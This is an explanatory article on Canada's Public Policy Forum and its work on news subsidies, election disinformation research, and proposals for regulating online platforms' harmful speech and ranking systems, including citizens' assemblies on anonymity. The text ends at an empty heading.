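# The Public Policy Forum of Canada: its work on digital democracy and AI policy

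## The organisation and its studies of news, platforms and elections

The Public Policy Forum (PPF) is a non-profit think tank in Ottawa. It brings governments, companies, unions and universities together to discuss public policy, and publishes research on the questions they take up. Shelly Ehrenworth and a group of government and business leaders founded it in 1987 because they worried that executives and civil servants worked too separately and that this made policy worse. Ehrenworth called the problem an "understanding gap", according to PPF's *About PPF*.

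PPF's core work is still bringing people together for discussions. From the start, its board mixed deputy ministers (the top civil servants in Canadian departments) with executives, labour leaders and academics. People at its meetings could repeat what they heard, but not say who said it. PPF now has about 200 member organisations and about 30 staff. The Public Policy Forum's *Membership* lists fees from $1,200 for a small non-profit to $20,000 for a company or public body with a budget above $500 million. Members get access to closed-door discussions. The rest of PPF's money comes from donations, event tickets and sponsorships, and partners who pay for particular projects. It has been a registered charity since 2012.

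Edward Greenspon, a former editor-in-chief of *The Globe and Mail*, became president in March 2016 and led PPF into work on the news business, then digital platforms, and later artificial intelligence. In November 2024 the Public Policy Forum (2024) named Inez Jabalpurwala, the founding president of the Brain Canada Foundation, as Greenspon's successor. Jabalpurwala started on 6 January 2025.

A platform is an online service, such as a social network or search engine, that distributes and ranks content made by others. Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or keep what users post. Algorithmic amplification happens when ranking software shows a post to far more people than would otherwise have seen it, usually because the software predicts that they will react. No one at the company has to choose the post. "Online harms" is the Canadian policy term for hate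 speech, harassment, threats, disinformation and similar harm done through platforms. Some of these are illegal and some are legal, and the legal ones cause most of the difficulty in drafting laws.

### The Shattered Mirror

Within two weeks in January 2016, two newspapers roughly as old as Canada closed, one in Guelph and one in Nanaimo, and the media companies Rogers and Postmedia announced new staff cuts. The federal government contracted the Public Policy Forum (PPF) to assess the state of the news industry and recommend what, if anything, to do about it. Three charitable foundations, the railway CN, TD Bank and two investment companies also contributed money. PPF published the resulting report, *The Shattered Mirror*, in January 2017.

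PPF focused on "civic-function" journalism, meaning coverage of legislatures, courts, city halls, school boards and the issues before them. It asked whether the decline of traditional media put that coverage at risk, whether digital outlets were filling the gap and, if not, which public policies would help while intruding least. Over the summer it added a question about "filter bubbles": whether algorithms were sorting citizens into separate streams of information.

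The researchers reviewed the literature, held six roundtables and, by PPF's count in Policy Options, dealt with about 300 people. PPF also hired Earnscliffe Strategy Group, a polling and consulting firm, to run six focus groups and an internet survey of 1,509 adults. PPF called this a random sample, but Earnscliffe stated more exactly that the respondents came from a panel kept by the polling company Leger, so the survey reached only people already on that panel.

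The financial evidence is the strongest part of the study. In 1950 Canadians bought 102 newspapers a day for every 100 households; by 2015 they bought 18. Daily papers' revenue from classified advertising fell from $875 million in 2005 to $119 million in 2015. The digital advertising market grew from $2.67 billion in 2011 to $4.6 billion in 2015, but the dailies' revenue from it fell from $246 million to $233 million. PPF counted 225 weeklies and 27 dailies lost to closure or merger since 2010.

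Newspapers were losing income quickly, but there was much less evidence that democracy suffers when they close. PPF listed "the effect on local democracy when newspapers or TV stations close" among the matters on which little was known. A follow-up, *Mind the Gaps*, partly addressed the question. It examined 20 small and mid-sized communities and found that the number and depth of newspaper articles on civic affairs fell sharply between 2008 and 2017. On its *Shattered Mirror* project page, PPF concluded that citizens were less informed as a result. That may well be right, but counting articles doesn't measure what residents knew.

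The recommendations build on section 19 of the Income Tax Act, which dates from 1965. It lets businesses deduct the cost of advertising in Canadian newspapers but not in foreign ones, and a companion section does the same for broadcasting. Neither section applied to the internet, so a Canadian company could deduct an advertisement on the *New York Times* website but not in the printed paper. PPF proposed that anyone buying digital advertising from an outlet that did not qualify should withhold 10 percent of the bill and send it to a new journalism fund. To qualify, an outlet would have to pay Canadian taxes, spend at least 75 percent of its editorial payroll on Canadians, and put at least 5 percent of its Canadian revenue into editorial work.

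| Recommendation | Money involved, by PPF's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extend Section 19 to digital advertising through the 10 percent levy | Raises $300 to $400 million a year |
| Charge sales tax on digital subscriptions and advertising sold by non-qualifying companies; rebate it for qualifying news | Rebate costs $40 to $50 million a year |
| Let foundations support non-profit news, and let some outlets become charities | Roughly neutral, apart from donors' deductions |
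| Tighten the copyright exceptions that let others reuse news | None given |
| Create a Future of Journalism & Democracy Fund | $100 million to start, then the levy |
| Legal advice for small and new outlets | Paid by the fund, amount undecided |
| A local service at The Canadian Press, the national news agency, with 60 to 80 journalists | $8 to $10 million a year |
| An Indigenous journalism service of similar size, run through the broadcaster APTN | $8 to $10 million a year |
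| A research institute on news and democracy | Up to $2 million a year |
| More weight on informing the public at the CBC, the public broadcaster | Reallocation within its budget |
| An end to digital advertising at the CBC | $25 million a year |
| Free reuse of CBC news, with attribution | None |

Besides raising money, the levy was meant to make it harder for governments to punish news organisations for their coverage. A government can cut a grant in the next budget, but PPF thought a dedicated tax that went to an arm's-length fund would be harder to use in this way. For the same reason, politicians would not run the fund. Thirteen members would appoint its board and choose their own replacements.

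### What Ottawa did about news

The federal government announced three programs to support journalism over five years in a fall economic statement and confirmed them in the following budget. In 2019 it also launched the Local Journalism Initiative, a $50 million program that helps news outlets hire reporters for underserved communities. PPF has since said that *The Shattered Mirror* "helped inspire" this initiative, as well as a journalism tax credit and charitable status for news organisations.

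The 2017 text supports PPF's claim for two of the three measures. The Local Journalism Initiative pays for the kind of reporter that PPF wanted The Canadian Press to hire, but it does so through individual outlets rather than a single agency. Charitable status matches one of the twelve recommendations almost word for word.

The tax credit is less likely to have come from PPF, which had considered tax credits at some length and rejected them. A government can easily remove them if it dislikes its coverage. They reward companies with a poor digital record as much as those with a good one, and new outlets feared that they would entrench established firms. They also tend to grow. Ontario's credit for interactive digital media cost $2.9 million in 2005-06 and $133 million in 2014-15, by which time newspaper companies had built it into their business plans. The federal credit more likely came from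 the newspaper industry. In 2016 a coalition of 146 Quebec papers was already asking its provincial government for a credit worth 40 percent of production costs. PPF still welcomed the federal package, although none of its three measures was the levy-financed fund at the centre of PPF's plan.

Five years later, PPF returned to the subject with *The Shattered Mirror: 5 Years On* (2022), which recommended a larger Local Journalism Initiative and an Australian-style law requiring Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, to help pay for journalism. By then there had been movement on at least six of the original twelve recommendations, as infonews.ca's *Ottawa needs to help level playing field* noted. Parliament passed an Australian-style law, the Online News Act, in 2023, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. For local papers that relied on Facebook for readers,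 this was close to the opposite of what PPF had wanted.

PPF published another report on local news, *The Lost Estate*, in 2025. Its current Democracy Project looks at how the loss of local news relates to polarization, trust and civic engagement, a link that the 2017 study left largely unproved.

### Subsidy and independence

A long-standing objection to publicly funded news is that reporters are supposed to watch the government that would be paying them. Many participants in PPF's focus groups thought government support conflicted with the purpose of the news media. When moderators asked them to reconcile that view with the loss of journalists, they often fell silent.

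PPF answered that the state had long been involved in news, generally at a safe distance from the journalists. Canada had a postal subsidy for publications before it was a country, and it has a public broadcaster, a broadcasting regulator and foreign-ownership rules. These examples show that subsidy is familiar, but not that it is harmless. The design of the fund was a better answer, but Ottawa did not create the fund. A tax credit for newsroom labour also requires somebody to decide who counts as a journalist. Once the credit was on its way, Greenspon and the journalism scholar Ivor Shapiro argued for defining journalists by what they do. They said such a definition would take away nobody's right to publish and would only give some people an advantage, but that advantage is what critics of subsidies object to.

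Others thought PPF had misread the industry. Two weeks after publication, Winseck (2017) replied with a critique, *Shattered Mirror, Stunted Vision and Squandered Opportunities*.

In April 2017 Terence Corcoran, a columnist at the *Financial Post*, criticised PPF in an account of a night inside "the Liberal party's undrained Public Policy swamp". His charge of partisanship is hard to sustain from the current board, which includes Lisa Raitt, a former Conservative cabinet minister now at CIBC Capital Markets, and the labour economist Jim Stanford. His other charge, that PPF is close to government and big business, is easy to document. The Public Policy Forum's *PPF Members* lists Finance Canada, the broadcasting regulator (the CRTC) and Canadian Heritage, the department responsible for cultural policy, along with TELUS and TD Bank. Serving deputy ministers sit on the board. In August 2017,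 seven months after *The Shattered Mirror*, Canadian Heritage agreed to contribute $500,000 to PPF, according to the department's *Grants and Contributions*. The money came from a fund for Canadian history, and the record does not link it to the journalism study.

The Public Policy Forum's *Funding* cites diverse funding as the organisation's defence against funders' influence. PPF draws on several kinds of income, tries to have more than one partner on every project and discloses who sponsored what. This protects it reasonably well against any single funder, but less well when funders want the same thing. Because its members include ministries, PPF has some reason to propose policies they would accept.

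*The Shattered Mirror* probably had its closest tie to newspapers. Greenspon had spent more than 20 years at the *Globe* and then worked for the owner of the *Toronto Star*, and he wrote in the afterword of feeling "great solidarity with journalists". His background is relevant to assessing PPF's finding that journalism deserves public help. PPF did, however, turn down the tax credits that publishers were asking for.

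### From news to harmful speech

*The Shattered Mirror* had only a few pages on false news, and they were cautious. PPF wanted platforms to correct errors as newspapers do, but it did not go as far as a German proposal to fine companies that failed to act within 24 hours. It was wary of letting either governments or companies' algorithms judge what was true.

*Democracy Divided*, which PPF produced with the University of British Columbia in 2018, treated hate speech and disinformation on platforms as threats to democracy in their own right. It connected them to the marketing tools that social media companies sell and to a few companies' dominance of the digital market, and it called for policy that would address the threat while respecting freedom of speech and of the press. The same year PPF published *Poisoning Democracy*, in which Chris Tenove, Heidi Tworek and Fenwick McKelvey proposed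 a content moderation council where platforms and outside groups would work out standards. Canadian broadcasters have a similar council that hears complaints. The state would not have to rule on individual posts, but, as is usual with industry bodies, somebody would have to make the companies take part and comply.

### The Digital Democracy Project

Neither proposal could establish how much disinformation Canadians encountered. PPF and the Max Bell School of Public Policy at McGill University set out to measure it during the federal election of 21 October 2019. Taylor Owen of McGill directed the project, Derek Ruths led the analysis of online data, and Peter Loewen led the surveys. The Rossy Foundation, the Luminate Group and the McConnell Foundation paid for it, with support from Mozilla.

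The design, which the team set out in the Public Policy Forum's *Lessons in Resilience* (2020), combined several kinds of data that researchers usually collect apart:

- Nine waves of surveys between late July and early November reached 14,554 citizens, with quotas for region, gender, language and age.
- A further 754 people let the researchers record which websites they visited over four weeks of the campaign. This group was not representative of the country.
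- Advertisements on Facebook and Twitter recruited 2,773 more people for a separate survey of those who follow politics there.
- On Twitter the team tracked 3,889 accounts, among them 1,280 candidates and 830 journalists, and 544 political hashtags.
- It also followed 1,575 Facebook pages and groups, 719 Instagram accounts and 181 forums on Reddit, and collected about 573,000 news articles.

The main finding was that disinformation "did not play a major role" in the campaign. The disinformation the team found was mostly uncoordinated and had limited effect. The notable exception was an unfounded rumour about why Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had left a teaching job years before. It passed from hints on Twitter to a blog and then to the *Buffalo Chronicle*, an American site known for false stories about Canadian politics. Along the way, the Conservative party put out a press release asking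 why Trudeau had left. Canadians contributed a good deal to the rumour, so a search for foreign bots would have missed most of it.

To look for bots, the team ran Botometer, a program that estimates whether an account is automated, on 168,846 of the most active Twitter accounts in its data. The program flagged 1 percent of them, which together had written 0.3 percent of all tweets. The researchers warned against relying on this result because nobody outside the companies has a set of accounts known to be fake on which to test such programs. They called the results of all bot studies "utterly uninformative". It is unusual for a team to disown a reassuring figure on the same page that reports it, and this makes the rest of the work easier to trust.

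The hate speech figure also needs careful interpretation. About 1 percent of roughly two million tweets on the hundred leading political hashtags (20,852 tweets) contained a word from a crowdsourced list of slurs. The count covers only English, includes tweets by people describing themselves as "queer", and misses abuse that contains no slur.

Browsing records showed far fewer people visiting partisan sites than the surveys suggested. In the surveys, 11 percent said they had got political news from the right-wing site Rebel News in the past week, and 10 percent named The Post Millennial. Among the 754 people whose browsing the team recorded, 1 percent visited Rebel News in four weeks and 0.26 percent, or two people, visited The Post Millennial. The two groups differ, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much people misreport what they read. But both methods put partisan sites near the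 bottom and the big broadcasters near the top, and the researchers based their view that Canadians have a mainstream news diet on that ranking.

None of this work can show whether anything people saw online changed their vote. Surveys can show that two things go together. The project's first bulletin, the Public Policy Forum's *DDP Research Memo #1* (2019), linked greater exposure to news, and especially to social media, with higher levels of misinformation. The news may mislead people, or, as the team came to think, people with strong convictions may follow the news closely and take from it what suits them. A survey that measures exposure and misinformation at the same time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either one is awkward for PPF, which had argued in 2017 that spreading more real news was the best defence against fake news. The 2020 authors conceded that political news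 as Canadians now get it "might not be an antidote to misinformation".

Experiments within the surveys give better evidence of cause and effect because participants are randomly assigned what they see. The team found that fact-checks could correct people who did not know something, but worked less well on people who firmly believed a falsehood. Fact-checks also hardly changed opinions on policy. For example, correcting facts about climate change had little effect on views of the carbon tax. But the experiments measured how one item affected an answer given minutes later, not how weeks of campaigning affect a vote.

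Platform data are limited in a different way. They record what people posted, shared or liked, not whether it persuaded them, and they include only what the companies let researchers see. Facebook's tool covered only public pages and public groups, and it didn't show how many people a post had reached. Twitter, where the data were richest, was a source of political news for only 16 percent of those surveyed. To estimate an effect on votes, researchers would need to know what particular people saw and how they voted, and compare them with a similar group who had not seen it. The team had no such data, and it said that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. Its finding is best read as showing that it found little in the public places where it looked, which is still useful to know about 2019.

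The team also saw warning signs, mainly in growing dislike between committed partisans and in Twitter users who followed and shared only their own side. A last phase, planned for early 2020, was to turn the research into policy by consulting experts and the public. PPF set up its expert commission that year, and the citizens' assemblies ran alongside it.

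## The expert commission on harmful speech and platform accountability

The Public Policy Forum (2020) announced the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression on 21 May 2020. Each year for three years, a small panel of prominent Canadians would study one problem that digital technology poses for democracy and recommend responses. Greenspon modelled the commission on the Cohen Committee, a federal committee whose 1966 report led to the hate speech offences in the Criminal Code. PPF chose the panel's members itself, so the panel had no official standing.

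The Government of Canada and the McConnell Foundation paid for the work. The federal money came from Canadian Heritage, according to a later Public Policy Forum release (2022). That department was also working on rules for online harms, so it was helping to fund advice it might have to act on. McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy ran the research, and MASS LBP, a company that designs public deliberations, ran citizens' assemblies alongside it.

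The best-known of the seven first-year members was Beverley McLachlin, Chief Justice of Canada until 2017. The others were:

- Rick Anderson, a political strategist at Earnscliffe, the firm PPF had hired for the surveys in *The Shattered Mirror*
- Julie Caron-Malenfant, head of a Quebec institute for citizen participation
- Adam Dodek, dean of common law at the University of Ottawa
- Amira Elghawaby, a journalist and human rights advocate
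- Jameel Jaffer, director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech
- Jean La Rose, former head of the Indigenous broadcaster APTN

The commissioners met by video for nine months, usually every two weeks, and heard from police officers, legal scholars, targets of hate, Facebook and Twitter. Nine people wrote the second report after six months of work. McLachlin, Anderson and Elghawaby stayed on from the first panel. Taylor Owen, the first panel's research advisor, became a member, and his McGill centre continued to supply the research. PPF called the research program independent, but it was less independent in the second year because Owen was on the panel.

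There was almost certainly no third report. PPF had planned a third commission, and McGill University's *Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression* describes *Harms Reduction* as the first of three annual reports. But early in 2022 Canadian Heritage changed its approach and convened its own expert group on online safety, whose members included Owen and another commissioner, the law professor Vivek Krishnamurthy. The department then asked for a third citizens' assembly to respond to that group's advice. The Public Policy Forum's *Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022), published that September, lists two Commission reports and describes the initiative as "intended to be three years long". The McGill centre now marks the project as completed.

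### Six recommendations

The Commission published its first report, *Harms Reduction*, in January 2021. The report, also called the Public Policy Forum's *Final Report 2020-2021* (2021), describes the commissioners as having a "bias toward regulating the system rather than the content". They reasoned that platforms earn money by holding people's attention, and that hateful or false posts hold it well. They cited the example of Facebook, which changed its news feed to favour authoritative news sources after the 2020 American election, then reversed the change a month later. A company that can do this is not a neutral carrier like a telephone network.

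The first of the six recommendations is a Duty to Act Responsibly, which Parliament would put into law. Social media companies, search engines, large messaging groups and other services that distribute users' content would have to show that they were taking reasonable measures to prevent harm and adjusting them when necessary. People hurt by a post could not sue a platform under this duty. A new regulator, at arm's length from the government and subject to review, would enforce the duty.

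The regulator would define the duty in a code of conduct, publish evaluations of each platform and fine companies that did not comply. The Commission wanted powers like those under discussion in Britain, where fines could reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue, and in the European Union, where the proposed limit was 6 percent. Small companies would face lighter requirements. A social media council, an idea from *Poisoning Democracy*, would bring platforms, civil society and citizens together to advise on the code, but the regulator would make the final decisions.

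These measures would work only if the regulator could verify what the companies were doing. Under the fourth recommendation, platforms would therefore have to publish regular risk reports covering removals, complaints, changes to the terms of service, and the number and training of moderators. The regulator could demand further information and audit algorithms. Platforms would also have to label automated accounts and disclose who was behind advertisements, not only during elections.

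The last two recommendations dealt with individual posts. "Notice and notice", which Canada already uses for online copyright complaints, requires a platform to forward a complaint to the person who posted the content but doesn't require it to remove anything. An e-tribunal, modelled on British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal, would settle disputes through mediation or, if that failed, orders and fines. Finally, the regulator could order a platform to remove a post within 24 hours if it contained a credible and imminent threat to someone's safety.

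Several witnesses had asked instead for the return of Section 13 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, which had let people take complaints about online hate speech to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The expert commission was reluctant because its members had heard that these cases drained the Human Rights Commission's resources and exposed its staff to threats. The members also feared that reviving the section would turn platform regulation into a partisan fight.

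### Why the Commission rejected takedown deadlines

Some governments require platforms to remove certain categories of content within a fixed time, often 24 hours, and fine them heavily if they don't. The Commission's example was Germany's Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG. The problem is that a company with little time to decide has an incentive to delete anything doubtful, because leaving up an illegal post risks a large fine and deleting a legal one usually risks only annoying a user.

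The Commission conceded that there was little evidence that platforms over-remove posts. The available figures came from the companies and could easily miss the effect. If a company responded to a new law by tightening its terms of service, it would remove more lawful posts but record them as ordinary violations of its own rules. The case against deadlines therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning seems sound, but it also applies to the Commission's own plan, since a company facing a fine of 10 percent of its revenue under a vaguely worded duty also has reason to be cautious. The risk is smaller under this plan because the regulator would punish patterns of failure instead of single mistakes.

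### One post, several routes

A hypothetical case shows how the complaint routes would work. Someone posts under a pseudonym that Dana Roy, a city councillor, is a parasite, adds a photograph of Roy's front door and invites readers to make Roy's life miserable.

Roy could first complain to the platform or write to the poster, and the Commission expected most disputes to end there. If this one didn't, Roy could send a formal notice explaining the complaint. The platform would have to forward the notice, or be liable for failing to, and keep both parties' identities confidential. The poster would then have a limited time to take the post down, but could also reply or ignore the notice. The Commission thought some people post in the heat of the moment and regret it, so a private complaint might be enough.

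Roy could also go to the e-tribunal, with or without sending a notice first. The tribunal could try mediation, order the poster to stop or impose a fine. If the platform had already deleted the post, the poster could challenge the deletion before the tribunal.

If the poster added that he would be at Roy's house that night with a gun, the regulator could order the platform to remove the post within 24 hours. The order could be challenged in court, and the tribunal or a court could later decide whether to restore the post. Roy could still call the police or sue for defamation, as he can now. Mohamad Fakih, a Toronto restaurateur who told the Commission about a hate campaign against him, won such a suit, but at a cost most people could not afford.

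Without a threat of this kind, the regulator would not rule on Roy's post. It would look at the tribunal's record, and many similar cases on one platform would count against the company. The poster would normally stay anonymous, but the regulator could name repeat offenders, subject to a court challenge. The citizens' assembly took a stricter position on anonymity.

The original post, made before the threat, is harder to judge. It is cruel and may well frighten Roy, but it might not break any law. The Commission said it was particularly concerned with speech that is offensive but legal, yet it gave the tribunal no test for deciding when such a post should be removed.

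### Jaffer's reservations

Jaffer signed the report but added a statement explaining why he could not fully endorse it. He agreed that Canada needed new regulation and praised the transparency proposals, but he was concerned that the Commission left the content of the proposed duty "almost entirely to Parliament and the new regulator to decide". He wanted to know which kinds of harmful speech would trigger the duty, and how the law would weigh free speech against privacy, equality and due process. He also pointed out that people disagree about what free speech itself requires, such as whether removing abuse limits speech or lets the targets speak.

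The commissioners deliberately left the standards vague because they thought the problem was too new, and the internet changed too quickly, for a fixed list of harms. They thought the government, the regulator and the social media council should work out the details in a code. This approach is reasonable for technical rules but less satisfactory for rules about speech, because the details determine what people may say, and Parliament would vote on the duty before anyone had seen them.

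Jaffer also asked why Canada should build a tribunal when it could require large platforms to run faster and more transparent appeals at their own expense. The Commission's answer drew on the historian Heidi Tworek, who had argued that a public tribunal would follow due process and precedent, which the companies' private procedures do not. A tribunal would also settle Canadian disputes in Canada. Facebook's Oversight Board, the company's outside appeals body, heard only a handful of cases worldwide and had no Canadian member. These are good reasons to want a public body at the end of the process, but the Commission did not estimate how many complaints there would be or what they would cost, and it did not show that a tribunal could cope with them. The companies might have to improve their own appeals first in any case.

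### How strong was the evidence?

The Commission relied mainly on testimony, 14 written submissions and eight commissioned papers and memos. Such evidence is useful for learning how existing remedies fail. Two detectives from the Toronto police hate crime unit, for example, explained how encryption and hidden identities obstruct investigations. But testimony and submissions are much less useful for learning how common online hate is or whether it is growing.

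The commissioners wrote that hate speech and other harms were "clearly on the rise" and cited cybercrimes recorded by selected police services, which rose from 17,887 in 2015 to 44,136 in 2019. But just over half of the 2019 cases were fraud (21,047) or identity fraud (1,920). Criminal harassment, threats, and indecent or harassing communications made up 9,770 cases, or about 22 percent, and the Commission's list has no separate category for hate speech. The figures also depend on what victims report and police record, so they are weak evidence of whether hate speech rose or fell.

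In a 2019 poll of 3,000 Canadians for Ryerson University, about half of those who got their news from Facebook, Twitter or YouTube reported seeing hate speech at least weekly. When respondents had to choose between protecting free speech and reducing hate speech, harassment and disinformation, 63 percent chose the latter. The poll is decent evidence that the public wanted action, but people differ in what they call hate speech.

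The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the Commission that there was still too little evidence of the extent and effects of the problem. It also warned that platforms would become censors of controversial speech if the law made them responsible for users' posts. Judging by the figures in the report, the association was largely right about the evidence. Greenspon offered a partial answer in his foreword. He recalled that Pierre Trudeau, who sat on the Cohen Committee before becoming prime minister, had changed his mind on the same question and come to think that the effect of hate propaganda on its targets mattered more than the size of the problem. That argument can justify having some law, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a modest law and a new regulator with a tribunal.

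### From posts to ranking systems

The Public Policy Forum published the commission's second report, *How to Make Online Platforms More Transparent and Accountable to Canadian Users*, in May 2022. It divided a platform into three parts: the inputs, or the posts and personal data that go in; the "closed box" of software that sorts and ranks them; and the outputs that users see. The commissioners acknowledged that *Harms Reduction* had dealt mostly with outputs. Laws on hate speech, advertising and privacy already applied to some of the inputs and outputs, but almost nobody outside the companies could examine the ranking systems.

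This changed the Commission's emphasis more than its position, since the first report had already blamed platform design and asked for audits. It also made the Commission's case easier to defend. A government needs good evidence of harm to justify removing speech, but the fact that nobody outside the companies can tell how much harm there is may be enough to justify letting researchers investigate.

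The 13 recommendations fall under transparency, accountability and empowerment. Some go well beyond how platforms rank content, including stronger whistleblower protection, a code of practice on disinformation, Indigenous control of Indigenous data, and a right to move one's data between services. The proposals on data, advertising, audits and liability most directly address the opacity of platforms' ranking systems.

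#### Access to data

A regulatory gatekeeper would force platforms to share data at three levels.

| Level | Who would have access | What they could see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The general public | The data a platform uses to choose posts and advertisements for them; public posts with very large audiences | Users apply to the platform for their own data |
| Tier 2 | Accredited researchers, journalists and civil society groups | Data for a specific research or reporting purpose | Ethics, security and privacy rules |
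| Tier 3 | A small number of specialised public-interest researchers | More detailed data with greater privacy risks | Stricter safeguards |

At the second level, researchers would decide which data they needed, so a company could not satisfy the law by releasing only what suited it. The gatekeeper, possibly operating under Canada's three federal research funding agencies, would approve requests and could act against both researchers and platforms.

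This access would have filled some gaps in the Digital Democracy Project's Facebook data. Researchers could use it to study how posts spread and whom the software showed them to. But the Commission defined the line between the second and third levels rather loosely, and much of the privacy protection would depend on where the gatekeeper drew it.

#### A universal advertising archive

Since 2018, Canadian law had required platforms to keep a register of political advertisements during federal elections. The Commission wanted to extend this to every advertisement, year-round, in one central archive with a standard format. Each entry would show who paid, how much they spent, whom they targeted and how many people they reached.

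This matters more for online advertising than for television because an online advertiser can aim a message at as few as a dozen people and run thousands of versions. Political opponents may never see a false claim, and so never answer it. Including all advertising also avoids having to decide what counts as political, but it means storing a vast number of commercial advertisements, and the Commission did not estimate the cost. The Commission considered banning micro-targeting, or aiming advertisements at narrow groups, but preferred to give the Privacy Commissioner more power to regulate it.

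#### Impact assessments and audits

The Commission wanted platforms to assess what harm a system could do before putting it into use. They would repeat these algorithmic impact assessments regularly because ranking software keeps changing. In high-risk cases, the assessment should cover whether to build the system at all. A separate human rights assessment would check the platform's policies and products against human rights law. Federal departments already had to complete a questionnaire broadly similar to the algorithmic impact assessment before using automated decision-making.

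An audit checks what a system does once it is running, for instance how much hate speech it circulates or whether it treats some groups worse than others. Companies can audit themselves or hire a contractor. Outside auditors who don't need the company's permission are more credible, but they often can't get the data, so the audit proposal depends on the rules for data access.

Audits can measure results even when nobody can fully explain the software. An appendix to the report describes "counterfactual" explanation as the most promising method. It identifies what would have had to be different for the system to reach another decision. In a hypothetical case, a user might learn that a video would not have appeared if she had been older or had not watched a certain channel. But she still wouldn't know which of these facts was decisive, or whether the system was biased.

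#### Liability for amplification

Canada was the only G7 country without a general law on when platforms are liable for users' content, though it had rules on their liability for copyright violations. The Commission proposed such a law. Users would remain responsible for what they posted, and platforms would receive protections consistent with the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, which limits their civil liability for other people's content. But a platform could be liable if it breached its duty in the way its algorithms selected and amplified content. Parliament might add a "safe harbour" that let companies ask courts to strike out lawsuits over such breaches by showing that they had acted in good faith, for example by taking part in impact assessments and cooperating with researchers.

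This approach is attractive because a company would answer for its own decision to promote a post, not for the fact that someone wrote it. But it is hard to decide what counts as promotion, since every ranked feed puts some posts above others and the Commission set no threshold. In its first report, in 2021, the Commission said that the duty would not be the basis for a civil wrong. In its second, it envisaged lawsuits for breaching the duty, without explaining the change.

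#### McLachlin's narrower plan

In an appendix to the second report, McLachlin addressed the constitutional side of the question Jaffer had raised. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits on expression, but a law has to set them. Parliament cannot leave unelected officials to decide which speech to allow, she wrote, and must define any restrictions "with considerable precision". She cited *R. v. Zundel*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a vague ban on spreading false news. Her argument is a serious problem for a code of conduct that leaves a regulator to define harmful speech, but it hardly affects the proposals on data access, advertising records and audits, which don't prohibit anyone's speech.

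McLachlin favoured starting with speech that Parliament had already made criminal, such as hate speech and terrorist speech. A new body could order removals, mediate complaints and impose penalties after a hearing, and Parliament could expand the scheme over time. She warned that court challenges might defeat the whole scheme if Parliament tried to do too much too fast. Under her plan, Dana Roy could get help with the threat, but probably not with the insults.

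## The citizens' assemblies and what Parliament did

While the Commission heard from experts, PPF asked members of the public what rules they would accept. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose residents by lottery, balancing the group to resemble the population. The members study a question and write recommendations. MASS LBP ran three assemblies for PPF, in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and Peter MacLeod chaired all of them.

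### From 12,500 letters to 42 members

In February 2020 the organisers mailed invitations to 12,500 randomly selected households. Anyone aged 18 or over at the address could accept. Nearly 400 people volunteered, or about 3 percent, according to the Public Policy Forum's *Canadian Citizens’ Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2021), and a lottery picked 42 of them. The Forum later reported more than 600 volunteers in both 2020 and 2021, but that figure probably applies only to 2021.

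The organisers balanced the lottery by gender, age, language, Indigenous identity, and province or territory, but not by ethnicity, income, education or familiarity with the subject. Balancing corrects for groups answering the letter at different rates. If retired people in Ontario volunteer more readily than young people in Manitoba, the organisers can still seat a suitable number of each.

Balancing can't correct for differences of opinion between those who volunteer and those who don't. Suppose half of Canadians think platforms are a serious problem, and they are three times as likely as the other half to accept the invitation. Three-quarters of the volunteers will hold that view, and if the pattern is the same in every province and age group, so will about three-quarters of the assembly. Something like this probably happened, since the members wrote that they had volunteered "because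 we are concerned about what we see online", and about 97 percent of the letters had produced no volunteer.

Because of the pandemic, the organisers rescheduled the meetings planned for Winnipeg and Ottawa. They replaced nine members who could not make the new dates. Three more left when the meetings moved online, so 39 people finished. They met 18 times, partly in separate eastern, western and French-speaking groups, and each member gave 43 unpaid hours. After hearing speakers, they drafted recommendations in small groups. The facilitators then phoned every member to ask what they disagreed with.

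Taylor Owen, the Commission's research advisor, was the first expert to address the assembly. Its members later heard from Chris Tenove, who had co-written *Poisoning Democracy* for PPF, and from Google, Facebook and the free-expression group PEN Canada. The range of views was reasonable, but the assembly and the Commission had learned about the problem from some of the same people, so their agreement on a new regulator and a tribunal is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

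### The disagreement over anonymity

PPF asked the 2020 assembly how Canada should respond to new digital technologies and reduce the harm from their misuse, especially harmful speech. The assembly's 33 recommendations, published in January 2021, included a regulator, a national code of conduct with penalties for both platforms and users, yearly independent audits, and user ownership of personal data. Others, such as Canadian content quotas for streaming services and subsidies for rural broadband, went well beyond harmful speech.

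The members were stricter than the Commission in two ways. They wanted large fines for platforms that failed to remove hateful content "in a timely fashion", an approach the Commission had rejected. They also wrote that "anonymity is not a right" and asked for laws to stop people from using it to escape the consequences of harmful, hateful or defamatory speech. The Commission chose to protect anonymity, with exceptions for people such as repeat offenders.

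The members proposed a "double-blind" scheme that would conceal each anonymous user's identity. The regulator would hold a second key, which it could use only under a court order or warrant in a criminal investigation. Jerard San Juan, the member who suggested the scheme, explained in a minority statement that he had wanted a right to "true anonymity" and had accepted the scheme as a compromise. He also urged officials to be very cautious about what they classified as hate speech.

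In the hypothetical case of the councillor Dana Roy, police investigating the gun threat could get a warrant and learn the poster's name. Roy could not use the key in a defamation suit, even though the members had listed defamation among the abuses they wanted to stop. The Commission's plan was looser in that its regulator could name a repeat offender without a criminal investigation.

The main drawback of the assembly's scheme is that somebody would have to record every anonymous user's identity, including those of the many who never abuse anyone, and those records could leak. The members were also too quick to write that the Charter protects no right to anonymity. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court treated anonymity as a privacy interest that the Charter's protection against unreasonable searches can cover.

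The later assemblies were more sympathetic to anonymity. The 2021 members wanted people with unpopular opinions to keep some anonymity, and the 2022 members advised against legislating on how platforms handle it. They suggested voluntary identity checks instead, so that users could choose to deal only with verified people. Further discussion may have changed some members' minds, but the assemblies' membership was also different.

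### Disinformation, then a panel of returning members

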